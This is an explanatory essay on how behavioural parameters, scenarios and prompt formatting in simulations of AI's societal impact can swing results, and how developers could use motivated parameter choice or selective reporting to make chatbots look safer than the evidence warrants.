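# Motivated parameter choice and safety-washing in AI developers' simulations of societal impact

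## Background: simulations of society as safety evidence

A simulation of societal impact is a computer model that estimates how an AI system would affect a whole population, such as how many people would change their minds about an election or lose their jobs. AI developers and groups that campaign for or against AI have reasons to build such models, because some effects appear only after a system has been released and millions of people use it. The results depend on assumptions about how people behave, and often nobody can check those assumptions against data. Anyone with a stake in the results can therefore choose assumptions that produce the results they want.

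Suppose a company's new chatbot has proved good, in laboratory tests, at changing people's minds on political questions. Before releasing it in a country of fifty million adults, the company has to judge whether it could shift public opinion there. The direct test would be to release the chatbot in some regions, hold it back in others and compare them a year later. But that experiment could cause the harm it is meant to measure, and people in different regions talk to each other, so the chatbot could also influence opinion where it wasn't released. *Simulation System Towards Solving Societal-Scale Manipulation*, a paper about AI-driven manipulation, calls real-world study at this scale "ethically and logistically impractical" and instead offers a simulated environment in which artificial people go about their lives and meet on a social network.

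To run the simulation, someone on the company's team has to enter a number for how likely a person is to change their view after one conversation with the chatbot. A number like this, which sets how simulated people act, is called a *behavioural parameter*, and the simulation's results depend heavily on it.

### What goes in and what comes out

The oldest of the three approaches that matter here is the rule-based *agent-based model*, in which many simulated individuals (the agents) interact according to rules, and the analyst observes the result for the whole population. The inputs are the agents' starting opinions, a network of who meets whom, and the rules. Opinions might run from 0 to 1. A common rule, bounded confidence, lets two agents influence each other only if their opinions are close, say within 0.2, and then moves each opinion some fraction of the way towards the other, say a tenth.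 Both the 0.2 and the tenth are behavioural parameters. The computer picks a pair of agents, applies the rule, and repeats this for thousands of rounds. The output is the distribution of opinions at the end. To add the chatbot, the team could include one more agent that interacts with all the others and whose opinion never changes.

In a *language-model population*, a large language model (the kind of program behind chatbots) generates what each simulated person says or does. The inputs are mostly text: a description of each person's age, job and politics, some memory of earlier exchanges, and instructions about who talks to whom. The analyst turns the resulting conversations into counts, such as the share of agents who end up in favour of a policy. Text replaced rules gradually. The review *Opinion dynamics* (2025) describes an early simulation from 2022 in which a language model put the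 agents' opinions into words during their exchanges, and later ones in which it also determines what agents do and how their opinions change. In *A Large Language Model-Driven Agent-Based Modeling Framework with Multi-Round Communication* (2026), a simulation of opinions about vaccination, dialogue and reflection replace most of the fixed numerical rules. The simulated society is limited to 95 members, which the paper attributes to the computing power that language models need.

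A simpler kind of simulation is the *silicon sample*, a set of survey or experiment responses that a language model generates to stand in for those of human respondents. The simulated respondents need not interact with each other.

Simulations that use language models as the population still contain assumptions about behaviour, but these enter through wording and other design choices rather than through parameters such as a persuasion rate. Li and Tao (2026), in *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation*, warn that the phrasing of a persona, how the program cuts off an agent's memory, or the order in which agents interact can dominate the results unnoticed.

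*Economic scenario models* usually don't simulate individuals. They use a table of workers by occupation and assumptions about what AI can do and how fast firms adopt it, and the computation can be as simple as multiplying these numbers together. As an invented example, suppose a country has 30 million office workers, AI can do 40% of their work, and half of all firms adopt it within five years. That amounts to 30 million × 0.4 × 0.5 = 6 million jobs' worth of work. The number of people left without a job is 2 million if two thirds of those affected find other work in that time, but 4 million if only one third do. More elaborate versions let wages and prices adjust, but they also require assumptions about how people and firms respond.

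Each of these models also needs a *scenario*, which is a set of assumed circumstances such as how quickly people adopt the system, what countermeasures governments or platforms take, and how many years the simulation covers. A *configuration* is one complete choice of model, parameters, prompts, scenario and outcome measure. A published result comes from one configuration, or a handful, out of the very large number the team could have run.

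### Why these models are so hard to check

Modellers have two standard ways of connecting a simulation to real data. *Calibration* means setting the parameters so that the model reproduces known data. The company might adjust the 0.2 and the tenth until its simulated country reproduces the opinion polls of the last two elections. *Validation* means testing the model against data that were not used to build or calibrate it, such as the polls of a third election. Calibration alone proves little, because very different sets of parameters can reproduce the same past polls but give different predictions about the effects of an unreleased chatbot.

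Validation is the better test, but it tends to be missing here. A weather forecaster finds out tomorrow whether today's forecast was right. The company is forecasting a harm that has not happened, from a product that nobody outside has used, so it has no record of the event to test against. Waiting only partly solves this. If the company releases the chatbot and opinion moves three points in a year, it might have moved one point without the chatbot, or four, and nobody can observe which. In *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy*, Luo, Arora and Guirado (2026) make this missing counterfactual their main objection to judging such simulations by predictive accuracy, as engineers do with ordinary machine learning. And if the simulation predicts harm and the company holds the chatbot back, that prediction is never tested.

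An AI developer can measure the effect of a single conversation in an experiment with volunteers, and it can compare simulated patterns of spread with data from real social networks where such data exist. But it can't measure in advance how these effects combine across a country over a year as opponents and journalists react, and the answer it needs depends on that combination.

When a simulation has not been properly tested, its realism can be mistaken for validation. The vaccination paper suggests that outputs such as its dialogue logs point towards a more demanding level of validation, since a language model can imitate a real conversation between two people. Li and Tao give a good reason to resist that inference. The methods for building such agents reward coherent, in-character text, so an agent can produce a convincing transcript while reaching its decisions in a way no human would.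 They also observe that much of the literature supports claims of realism with a few chosen transcripts and gives little information on how much the results vary from run to run.

### Safety cases and risk thresholds

A simulated result can affect a release decision as evidence in a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a specified use. A chatbot developer's safety case might claim that the chatbot won't shift national opinion by more than a stated amount, and cite a simulation in support. Engineers would expect the argument to name the conditions it depends on.

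A *risk threshold* is a stated level of risk or capability at which a developer or regulator requires some action, such as extra safeguards or a halt to the release. The company might commit to holding the chatbot back if the estimated shift exceeds one percentage point. A simulation's estimate can then determine whether the chatbot is held back, and a modest change in one behavioural parameter may be enough to move that estimate across the threshold.

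### Where "safety-washing" comes from

The word "safety-washing" comes from "greenwashing", which the environmentalist Jay Westerveld coined in a 1986 essay about hotels. The hotels asked guests to reuse towels for the sake of the planet, which saved on laundry, but often did little else about waste. Scholl (2022) proposed the equivalent for AI in *Safetywashing*, a short post on the forum LessWrong. His opening example was an oil company that spends little on a butterfly preserve and many millions on advertisements about it. He expected that as concern about AI grew, more people would have an incentive to present their projects as more helpful to safety than they were. The term may be older, since one reader commented on the post that people working on AI ethics had used it a lot in 2018.

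A longer forum post, *Beware safety-washing*, followed in January 2023 and defined the term as misleading people into thinking that a product is safe, or that safety is a big priority for a company, when this isn't so. Its examples are fairly mundane. A company can concentrate on whichever approach to safety suits it, or set up a safety team, feature it in the press and give it little power. The post lists a false sense of security among the harms, along with a weaker incentive to do costly safety work, since a company already seen as safe gains less from doing it.

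The meaning then shifted from conduct towards measurement. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked whether benchmarks (standard tests) presented as measures of safety actually measure how capable a model is. They scored dozens of models on general ability and on safety benchmarks, then correlated the two sets of scores. For MT-Bench, a conversation test that researchers had used to assess alignment with human preferences, the correlation was 78.7%, close to the 81.5% they cite between the mathematics scores of two American college entrance exams. A developer could therefore train a bigger model and advertise its higher score as progress on safety.

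The abstract of *Safety Washing*, from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), extends the term to the systematic overestimation of language models' safety by existing evaluation methods, and proposes an index for auditing it. The abstract also says that the paper introduces the term, which seems wrong given the earlier posts and the 2024 paper. In this sense, safety-washing can happen without anyone intending it. That stretches the word, I think usefully, because intent is so hard to establish in this subject. A workable definition that stays close to the older sense is *presenting a product or organisation as safer, or more careful about safety, than the evidence warrants*.

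### Error, motivated choice, selective reporting, fabrication

Suppose published experiments put the chance that one conversation changes a person's view between 1% and 4%, and the results of an AI company's simulation look harmless at 1% and alarming at 4%. The company publishes a chart based on 1%. It could have arrived at that figure in several ways.

An analyst may have misread a table and entered 1% by mistake. This is *honest error*, because the analyst would have made the same mistake if it had made the chatbot look worse. Or the team may have started with 4%, disliked the result, gone back to the experiments and concluded that the ones behind the 1% were better designed. They may be right, but this is *motivated parameter choice*, because they wouldn't have gone back if they had liked the first result. Motivated parameter choice means choosing among defensible parameters or scenarios,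 knowingly or not, based on which give the wanted result. If the team ran the model with both values but published only one result, that is *selective reporting*. *Fabrication* would be publishing a chart that no run of the model produced.

Except in cases of fabrication, every sentence the company publishes about its model can be true, including the citation for the 1%, and the public can still be more reassured than the evidence supports. Safety-washing can also happen without a plan, since people are good at finding sincere reasons for the convenient option.

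Outsiders can rarely tell from a single result which of these happened. A series of results can be more informative, because honest errors should scatter in both directions, whereas motivated choices lean towards the interest of whoever makes them. Even a consistent lean isn't conclusive, because honest modellers who share a flawed dataset will all err the same way. Selective reporting is easier to establish, provided someone can see the unpublished runs, and Li and Tao point out how much room there is for it when a paper highlights only a few trajectories.

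The same applies to a campaign group that wants the chatbot banned, starts at 1%, and then argues for 4% because the first result wasn't striking enough.

### How far developers rely on such simulations today

No well-documented case is known of an AI developer basing a release decision on a simulation of society. This finding is provisional, because an example may exist in an internal memo or in one of the long safety documents that companies publish with their models. AI companies and advocates do publish social or economic simulations, such as Anthropic's economic scenarios and Emergence World, but publishing a simulation does not show that a developer used it to decide on a release.

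Deployment simulation is the method most similar to simulations of society that has a documented role in release decisions. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (OpenAI, 2026) and the research paper behind it, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), describe the method. OpenAI takes recent conversations between users and an older model, deletes the older model's reply, has the unreleased model write a new one, and counts how often the new replies contain misbehavior. OpenAI says insights from the method have already informed its deployment decisions.

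OpenAI preregistered predictions of how often GPT-5.4 Thinking would show 20 kinds of undesirable behaviour, then compared them with real traffic after release. Across all the releases it studied, most of them retrospectively, the median prediction was off by a factor of 1.5, and the worst errors were roughly ten times larger. This is a respectable record, and OpenAI could establish it only because the rate of bad replies can be measured in traffic within weeks. However, the method simulates only the model's replies, using conversations in which the human side is already written. It can't answer the question about national opinion because it doesn't simulate whether people change their minds or discuss it with others.

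*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how developers can meet their safety duties under the EU's AI Act, and it lists simulations among the acceptable methods of evaluation. A developer that signs the code must build risk scenarios, estimate the probability and severity of harm, and justify in detail why the remaining risk is acceptable, which comes close to a safety case. The developer must base its risk tiers, a form of risk threshold, on measurable capabilities, and may also use risk estimates. According to the Georgetown research centre CSET, harmful manipulation is one of four risks that developers following the code must always assess. The European Commission notes that the safety chapter applies only to the few companies with the most advanced models, but those are the companies whose chatbots could plausibly shift public opinion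 in a country.

Safety-washing through social simulation is therefore mostly a future risk. Luo and colleagues expect governments to adopt language-model simulations slowly, which they think leaves time to set rules before bad practice becomes habit. They propose, for example, that whoever commissions a simulation should not control its validation.

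## How a behavioural parameter decides a simulated outcome

Suppose the company with the persuasive chatbot is worried about one false belief, such as that officials routinely throw away postal votes. The chatbot has convinced some people, who now repeat the claim to others. The company decides to hold back the release if more than 10% of the country's fifty million adults would end up believing it. A very small model can produce an answer, and that answer depends almost entirely on one number.

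### A belief that spreads by contact

Each person in the model has c = 10 contacts a week with other people. Someone who picks up the belief passes it on for d = 4 weeks and then stops talking about it. The chance that any one of those contacts persuades the listener is p. As long as almost everyone is still unconvinced, a new believer therefore convinces on average

R = c × p × d

other people. Epidemiologists use the same quantity for infections and call it the reproduction number. If R is below 1, each round of new believers is smaller than the last and the belief dies out. If R is above 1, the rounds grow until believers mostly run into people who already agree with them.

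To find out where the growth stops, let z be the share of the population that the belief finally reaches. Each believer makes 40 contacts in four weeks, so over the whole episode an average person has 40z contacts with believers, of which Rz would be enough to persuade. If contacts happen at random, the chance of escaping all of them is exp(−Rz). The people who escape make up the share 1 − z, and so

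z = 1 − exp(−Rz).

A computer solves this by trying values of z until the two sides agree.

| p | R | Final share reached | Decision under a 10% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.8 | close to zero | release |
| 3% | 1.2 | about 31% | hold back |
| 4% | 1.6 | about 64% | hold back |

When p is 2%, a thousand initial believers convince 800 people, who convince 640 more, and so on, until the total reaches about 5,000. When p is 3%, the total is nearly 16 million. That one-point difference changes whether the company releases its chatbot. A much smaller difference can also change the decision, because the final share crosses 10% when p is about 2.63%. A team that enters 2.6% gets a final share of about 8%, and a team that enters 2.7% gets about 14%.

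Above the tipping point, small disagreements about p also produce larger disagreements about the outcome. Raising p by a tenth, from 3% to 3.3%, raises the final share by about two fifths, from 31% to 44%.

### Why data rarely settle the number

Few contacts persuade anyone, so measuring the persuasion rate precisely takes many of them. If researchers followed 1,000 contacts and counted 25 conversions, their estimate would be 2.5%, with a margin of error of about one percentage point. Within that range, the simulated outcome can vary from the belief dying out to the belief reaching half the country.

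A larger study would shrink the margin but wouldn't remove the other difficulties. Friends tend to resemble each other, so two of them may adopt the same belief because they read the same newspaper, and an observer would mistake that for persuasion. The chance of persuasion also differs between beliefs and between listeners. An experiment that assigns people to conversations at random avoids the newspaper problem, but it still measures something different from p.

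Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, report some of the strongest experiments of this kind, with 6,923 people as the targets of persuasion. In the three experiments about attitudes, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, typically for 14 minutes, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unpolitical. Relative to the control group, AI persuaders shifted ratings by about 14 points, elite competitive debaters by about 8 and members of the public by about 5.

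To get from 14 points to p, a hurried team at the company might read the figure as a 14% chance of persuasion, although an average shift of 14 points could also mean that everybody moved a little. The team then has to guess what share of everyday contacts resemble a 14-minute conversation on one topic. If it guesses one in seven, p is 2% and the belief dies out. If it guesses one in five, p is 2.8% and the belief reaches about 21% of adults. The experiment didn't measure this share because it gave every participant a conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues note that such long exchanges are hard to reproduce outside a paid survey, and that people who wouldn't opt into them may respond differently.

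The next gap in the evidence is how quickly persuasion fades. When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, with an uncertainty range of 0.4 to 3.3, and the effect of the human persuaders was no longer detectable. This is valuable evidence because few persuasion studies follow people for so long, but one late measurement doesn't show how the effect declined over those months. If it shrank by a constant proportion each month, it halved every two to five months. Most of it might instead have vanished in the first fortnight, with a small part persisting. A modeller could defend either assumption when choosing how long a believer stays convinced.

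People may also talk to a chatbot many times. Nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations sustain the effect or weaken it, which Hackenburg and colleagues list as a question for future work. Participants also did not face an equally capable AI arguing the other side, as voters might during an election campaign.

The spread model depends on people passing the belief on, but the experiments measured what people thought after a conversation, not whether they went on to convince anyone else. After the chatbot persuades the first believers, people persuade each other, so the 5-point effect of ordinary people is arguably a better guide to this later spread than the AI's 14-point effect. Even the 5-point figure comes from people whom the researchers paid to persuade strangers who had agreed to listen.

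### The other levers

Even if everyone agreed on p, the company would still have to choose several other assumptions, most of which can individually reverse the decision.

**Network shape.** The model above gives everyone ten contacts a week. The average is still ten if a tenth of the population has 37 contacts and everyone else has 7. If people also meet others in proportion to how many contacts those others have, then with p at 2% the belief no longer dies out but reaches about 23% of adults, because well-connected people both hear it and repeat it more often. The belief can spread more slowly if people talk mostly within tight circles of friends, because many of a believer's contacts are then with people who already agree.

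**Share exposed.** So far the belief has started with a handful of people, but a chatbot with millions of users can convince many people directly. Suppose p is still 2% and contacts are equal. If the chatbot persuades 1% of adults, conversation between people raises the total to about 4.5%. If it persuades 5%, the total is about 17%, and the company has to hold the chatbot back.

A belief that starts with few people spreads slowly, so a short time span can hide its eventual reach. With p at 3% and one believer in every ten thousand adults on the first day, the belief reaches fewer than 1% of people in six months, but 31% if the run is left to finish. A study of "effects in the first six months" would accurately report a result well below the limit.

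If journalists and fact-checkers get believers to stop talking about the belief after three weeks instead of four, R falls from 1.2 to 0.9 and the belief dies out. The company may assume that these countermeasures will work. A group campaigning against the chatbot may assume that there will be none, with no better evidence.

**The comparison case.** A modeller who compares the 31% with a country where nobody spreads the belief attributes all of it to the chatbot. But human campaigners might have spread the belief anyway. If p would have been 2.9% without the chatbot, about 26% of adults would have come to believe the claim, and the chatbot added only five percentage points. Hackenburg and colleagues say researchers need to know how often AI persuasion replaces other persuasion, and how often it reaches people who would otherwise have seen none, before they can estimate the net effect on society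 from effects per conversation.

The company could report the mean, the bad tail or the worst-affected group, and each would correctly describe what the model produced. If the team gives p an 80% chance of being 2%, a 15% chance of being 3% and a 5% chance of being 4%, the average final share is about 8%, which is under the limit, but there is a 20% chance that the share is 31% or more. An average over people can mislead in the same way. In the network with unequal contacts, the belief reaches 23% of people overall but 65% of the well-connected tenth.

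A team that tries many combinations of these settings can produce a much wider range of outcomes than it could by changing any one of them. If language models simulate the population, the team can also vary the model and the prompts.

### Many parameter sets, one past record

Calibration doesn't remove this freedom. In the spread model, suppose an earlier rumour about postal votes reached 31% of adults, and the company has a weekly record of its spread.

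With d at four weeks, a model with 10 contacts a week and p = 3% reproduces the record, and so does one with 30 contacts a week and p = 1%. Both give R = 1.2, and their results match in every week because c and p enter the calculation only as a product. More data on how many people believed the rumour, and when, would therefore not help to distinguish the two models.

The two models give different predictions if the social network introduces a restriction that removes three contacts a week for everyone. In the model with 10 contacts, R drops to 7 × 0.03 × 4 = 0.84 and the next rumour dies out. In the model with 30 contacts, R drops only to 27 × 0.01 × 4 = 1.08, and the rumour reaches about 14% of adults. Only the first model stays within the 10% limit, though both fit the past data equally well. Statisticians call parameters like these *non-identifiable*, meaning that the available data cannot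 separate them.

Measuring c separately, for example with contact diaries, would help. But the team must first decide whether scrolling past a friend's post counts as a contact, and must assume that the old rumour's persuasion rate applies to a new one that a chatbot started. Models with hundreds of parameters have many more of these trade-offs.

### CovidSim: 940 parameters, a few of which matter

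CovidSim is a large agent-based model of epidemics from Imperial College London. The British government relied partly on its results, published as "Report 9", when deciding how to contain COVID-19 in March and April 2020. Edeling, Arabnejad and colleagues (2021) later ran a thorough *sensitivity analysis* of the model in *The Impact of Uncertainty on Predictions of the CovidSim Epidemiological Code*, varying its inputs to see how much its output changed.

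The researchers counted 940 input parameters in the model. Many, such as those for vaccination, had no role in simulating COVID-19. With advice from the Imperial team, the researchers varied 60 at some stage and narrowed these down to 19 for the final analysis. They gave each of the 19 a plausible range, based on data or expert opinion, and ran the model 3,000 times for each of two scenarios.

Three parameters accounted for roughly half of the variation in predicted deaths in one scenario and two thirds in the other. One was biological, the time between catching the virus and becoming infectious. The other two, how far social distancing reduces people's contacts and how long sick people take to start isolating, depend on behaviour.

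In the stricter scenario, schools and universities closed and social distancing began whenever more than 60 new patients a week entered intensive care. Report 9 had projected 8,700 total deaths in this scenario, and a later release of the code gave 9,500. The average over the new runs was almost double that, and the highest outcomes, which were unlikely but possible, were five to six times Report 9's figure. Edeling and colleagues also compared the relative spread of the outputs with that of the inputs, and found that CovidSim magnified the uncertainty about threefold in the stricter scenario and twofold in a looser one.

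The choice of scenario also mattered a great deal. Actual deaths in Britain were well above the predictions for the stricter scenario, and the predictions for the looser one were closer but still did not fit well. The researchers concluded that someone would have to adjust the scenario after the event to make the model match.

None of this suggests that anyone slanted CovidSim. Its developers helped with the analysis, and Report 9 never claimed that it would match the death counts of the following months. It mainly argued that the country would need several measures at once and that doing nothing would be disastrous. A ranking of policies like that can hold despite large errors in the totals, but a conclusion that depends on a fixed limit may not. In the example Edeling and colleagues use, a single prediction of demand for intensive care beds can fall below the number available, while the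 same model, with equally reasonable inputs, gives a substantial chance of exceeding it. The company's 10% limit has the same problem.

### Climate economics and the charge that models can yield any answer

Economists have been arguing for years about whether this much freedom makes *integrated assessment models* worthless. These models link a model of the economy to a model of the climate, and governments use them to estimate the social cost of carbon, which is the monetary damage from emitting one more ton of carbon dioxide.

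Pindyck (2017), in *The Use and Misuse of Models for Climate Policy*, calls these models "close to useless as tools for policy analysis" and says they create an illusion of knowledge and precision. In a 2013 article, he wrote that a modeller can "obtain almost any desired result because key inputs can be chosen arbitrarily". He would prefer to ask a panel of experts for their combined opinion.

The official American estimates show what he means. An important input is the discount rate, the percentage by which a model marks down future harm for each year of delay. Metcalf and Stock (2017), in *Integrated Assessment Models and the Social Cost of Carbon*, set out the government's 2016 figures for a ton emitted in 2020. The average estimate was $12 at a discount rate of 5%, $42 at 3% and $62 at 2.5%. The 95th percentile at 3% was $123. The estimate also depends on whose harm is counted. In 2008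 the American road safety agency used $2 a ton when it counted only damage to the United States, and $33 when it counted damage to the whole world.

Data can't settle the discount rate, because part of the disagreement is about how much the present generation owes to later ones. Metcalf and Stock accept that this debate is unlikely to end soon, and that 35 years of research had done little to narrow the likely range for how much the planet warms when greenhouse gases double.

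Metcalf and Stock nevertheless call it "misguided" to abandon the models. Weyant (2017), in *Some Contributions of Integrated Assessment Models of Global Climate Change*, likewise attributes much of the uncertainty to gaps in the underlying science, which would remain without the models. A government that declines to estimate the cost of carbon in effect sets it at zero, a value almost nobody defends. An American court ruled in 2008 that the road safety agency had acted arbitrarily by doing this. Metcalf and Stock also doubt that a panel of experts would be an improvement. Outsiders could not reproduce its reasoning, and governments tend to pick such panels to balance viewpoints, which invites political influence.

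I find this reply convincing as an argument for using models. An expert who says that a chatbot won't shift public opinion has also assumed something about p, but the assumption is harder to notice. The reply doesn't answer Pindyck's main point, though, because the range from $12 to $123 came from a process that its defenders consider sound.

That process also had protections that a company's own simulation may lack. The government ran three competing models built by different academics and weighted them equally, with 150,000 runs for each discount rate. It published results for several rates side by side, and the public could comment. Metcalf and Stock still wanted regular review by outside experts, partly because people would suspect political influence whether or not there was any.

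## How the set-up of a language-model population changes its results

Anyone can inspect and dispute the persuasion rate p in the spread model. A language-model population has no such number, and how easily its members change their minds depends partly on settings that few readers would think to question.

### Building a simulated town

To simulate 1,000 adults who hear the rumour about postal votes, some of them from the chatbot, the team would have to make free choices at every step.

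1. The team picks a language model. It can use its own company's or a competitor's, and most come in several sizes and versions.
2. It decides how much randomness to allow. A language model gives every possible next word a probability, and a setting called temperature controls how often it picks the less likely ones. At zero it almost always takes the likeliest word, so similar people give nearly identical answers. Some newer models have a setting for how long they reason instead.
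3. It writes a persona for each person. The team chooses which facts to include (only age and sex, or also income, religion and past votes), whether to take them from a real survey, and whether to write them as prose, a list or a table.
4. It gives the agents a memory, which could cover the last two rounds or the last twenty, word for word or in summary.
5. It decides who meets whom, how many people are active in each round, and how many posts each of them sees.
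6. It writes the instructions, including what agents may do and whether their opinions can change.
7. It turns the text into numbers. It could ask each agent whether the rumour is true, or infer this from what the agent posted. If an answer is unusable, it can ask again, drop that person or count the answer as a no.

With just three defensible options at each of the seven steps, the team can choose among 3⁷ = 2,187 configurations. Most steps involve several choices, so the real number is far higher. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) sorts the choices into thirteen kinds, and three options for each would give about 1.6 million configurations.

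### How much the choices matter for survey answers

The effect of these choices is easiest to measure in silicon samples, because researchers can compare simulated answers with those of real people. Cummins (2025), in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, made this comparison for 85 people from a large psychology dataset. All of them had filled in a questionnaire on "belief in a just world", the idea that people generally get what they deserve, and rated their gut feelings towards African-Americans and European-Americans.

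Cummins had nine language models answer questionnaires on behalf of each of the 85 people. The 252 configurations differed in the model, its temperature or reasoning effort, and the information it received about the person (none, age and gender, or a detailed profile). They also differed in whether the model answered all the questions at once, one questionnaire at a time, or one question at a time.

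None of the configurations ranked people well. On belief in a just world, the correlation between simulated and real scores ranged from −0.24 to 0.40, so some configurations got the order slightly backwards. The overall distribution of answers was also off. The simulated scores would have to move by an average of 19% of the scale's length to match the real ones, compared with 5% between two random halves of the human sample.

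A social scientist would probably care most about the correlation between the two questionnaires, which was 0.26 among the real participants. Across the configurations it ran from −0.40 to 0.78, a range wide enough to support opposite conclusions about human psychology. The most accurate configuration used GPT-3.5 at a temperature of 1 and gave 0.24. There is no theory of which temperature best resembles a person, but changing only the temperature gave 0.00 at 0.5 and −0.18 at 1.5.

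Configurations that did well on one test often did poorly on another. For example, those that ranked people more accurately by their belief in a just world were, if anything, slightly worse at reproducing the relationship between the questionnaires.

The human benchmark is imprecise because it has only 85 participants, so Cummins tested how well one half of them predicted the correlation in the other half. The median error was 0.24, compared with 0.26 for the silicon samples, so a typical configuration was nearly as good a guide as 42 other people. This comparison makes the average result look respectable, but it doesn't explain the disagreement between configurations, whose estimates covered the full range from −0.40 to 0.78 even among those with the temperature at zero. The configuration that most often beat the human half received no information about the people it was supposed to simulate.

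Cummins's second study re-examines a well-known success by Argyle and colleagues from 2023. They took respondents from the 2016 American National Election Study, hid one of each person's answers and had GPT-3 fill it in from the others. They then compared how strongly answers, such as party and church attendance, were associated in the real and the simulated data. The two sets of associations correlated at .72.

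Cummins repeated the exercise with 500 of the respondents and 66 configurations, 13 of which didn't produce enough usable answers to analyse. Among the other 53, the correlation ranged from .23 to .84, with a median of .58. Depending on the configuration chosen, a researcher could have reported anything from something close to failure to a bigger success than the original. Some configurations left very few respondents with complete answers, in one case six, but the correlation still ranged from .23 to .78 among configurations with at least 100.

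The best configuration here used GPT-3.5 at a temperature of 1.5. In the first study, the same model at the same temperature, given a full profile of each person, was among the weaker ones at relating the two questionnaires. Good results on one task are therefore weak evidence that a configuration will do well on another.

As a remedy, Cummins also tried choosing the configuration on one half of the people and testing it on the other half, which helps only if there is enough data. It worked fairly well with the election data, where the correlation fell only from 0.88 to 0.80. It failed with the 85 participants. The winning configuration matched the first half almost exactly, but gave −0.02 in the second half, where the true figure was 0.36.

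### Which choices dominate

In *The Prompt Is the Analytic Choice* (ICML 2026), Crainic, Yee and Koh apply specification curve analysis to simulated political opinion, which means they list the defensible ways of doing a study, run them, and look at the whole range of results. Their grid had 2,592 cells across six models, with 600 specifications on three questions from the 2024 election study. They varied the model, persona, question framing, temperature, the register of the background instructions and the number of example answers in the prompt.

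On gun control, the framing of the question accounted for 16% of the variation in the answers, about two and a half times as much as the choice of model. On the other two topics, the model mattered most, so a team that tested its set-up on only one topic could misjudge which choice matters most on another.

The direction of the difference between the parties was surprisingly stable. It was the same in 95% of specifications on two questions and in 83% on the third. But on the well-posed questions, the simulated gap was 1.7 to 2.2 times the real one. These results are good enough for a researcher who wants to know whether Democrats and Republicans disagree about guns, but not for a company with a limit in percentage points, which needs an accurate estimate of the effect's size.

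Results also vary between runs of the same configuration, and how much they vary depends on the outcome measured. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 10 prompts, 100 times each. Repetition alone accounted for a third of the variation in how much the models came up with. The choice of prompt accounted for only 4% of that variation, but for 36% of the variation in originality. These were creativity tasks, so the percentages won't carry over to simulated citizens, but they are a reason to distrust any single run.

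### When simulated people interact

Cummins warns that these results may not apply to simulations in which agents interact, because those involve different choices. Ye and colleagues tested two such simulations, running each condition 30 times.

In each round of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Two copies of a language model played ten rounds against each other, both with the persona of a strategic player who wants the highest long-term payoff. The researchers wrote that persona in three ways, as two sentences of prose, as a bullet list, and as a small table.

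Ye and colleagues reported in May 2026 that replacing prose with a bullet list lowered cooperation by 76 percentage points in GPT-5.2 and by about 1 point in DeepSeek V3.2. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, October 2026) gives fuller results.

| Model | Change in cooperation, prose to bullet list | Change in cooperation, prose to table |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | −75 points | −1 point |
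| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −78 points | −14 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −36 points | −36 points |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −1 point | −8 points |

GPT-5.2 cooperated 98% of the time when its persona was written as prose and 23% of the time when it was written as a bullet list. A researcher might conclude that strategic agents learn to trust each other, or that they don't, depending on the format. The effect of the format also differs between models. GPT-5.2 cooperates about as much with a table as with prose, whereas Gemini cooperates about as much with a table as with a bullet list. DeepSeek's cooperation barely changes with the bullet list but falls somewhat with the table.

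The three versions differ slightly in wording. The prose version begins with a statement that the model is a "strategic participant", while the list version consists of short commands. Still, most people writing a persona would consider the difference a matter of taste.

Other changes mattered less. GPT-5.2 cooperated 19 percentage points more often when the instructions described the choices in moral terms, as cooperating fairly or exploiting the other person. Changing how the agents saw the history of past rounds shifted its cooperation rate by at most 6 points. The 19-point rise means that GPT-5.2 cooperated at most 81% of the time without the moral wording, yet with the same prose persona it cooperated 98% of the time in the experiment on formats. The most likely reason for this difference is that the two experiments explained the rules of the game in different words.

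Ye and colleagues also had each model play against simple fixed opponents, such as one that always cooperates and one that copies the other player's last move. Switching GPT-5.2 from prose to the bullet list changed cooperation by an average of 27 points against these opponents, compared with 75 between two copies of the model. The effect was plausibly larger between copies because one early defection provokes another and cooperation never recovers. Interaction can also hide a difference, as when switching GPT-5.2 from prose to the table had an effect of 59 points against fixed opponents but only 1 point between two copies.

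An agent's behaviour in isolated tests may be a poor guide to how a thousand agents behave together. This is a problem if the chatbot company tries to estimate the missing p by running a thousand separate conversations with simulated people and counting how many change their minds. The estimate would still be worth making, because it would at least give others a specific number to dispute.

### The echo-chamber experiment

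The second simulation looks more like the company's problem. A hundred agents discussed the regulation of advanced AI on a social network for 15 rounds. Each had a fixed stance, saw recent posts from its neighbours, and could post, repost, reply or stay silent. The researchers measured how much agents kept to their own side, using the share of same-side interactions and a score called assortativity. The score runs from −1 to 1 and is positive when agents interact with their own side more often than they would by chance.

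In the May results, the share of interactions within the same camp depended on the starting network. It rose from 46% to 54% when neighbours were slightly more likely to agree from the outset, turning mostly mixed conversation into a mild echo chamber. It was 76% when supporters of regulation held the best-connected positions and 69% when opponents did. A simulation should respond to these changes, because they describe different societies. The researchers object to choices that change the result even though they describe the same society.

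Persona format turned out to be one of these. In the October experiments, writing the personas as prose instead of bullet points lowered GPT-5.2's assortativity by 0.19. In the May runs, moving from the least to the most like-minded starting network had raised it by 0.15. In other words, the layout of the persona text had an effect at least as large as a real change in who knows whom. (The prose also gave the agent's stance in words, where the bullets used a number with a key.)

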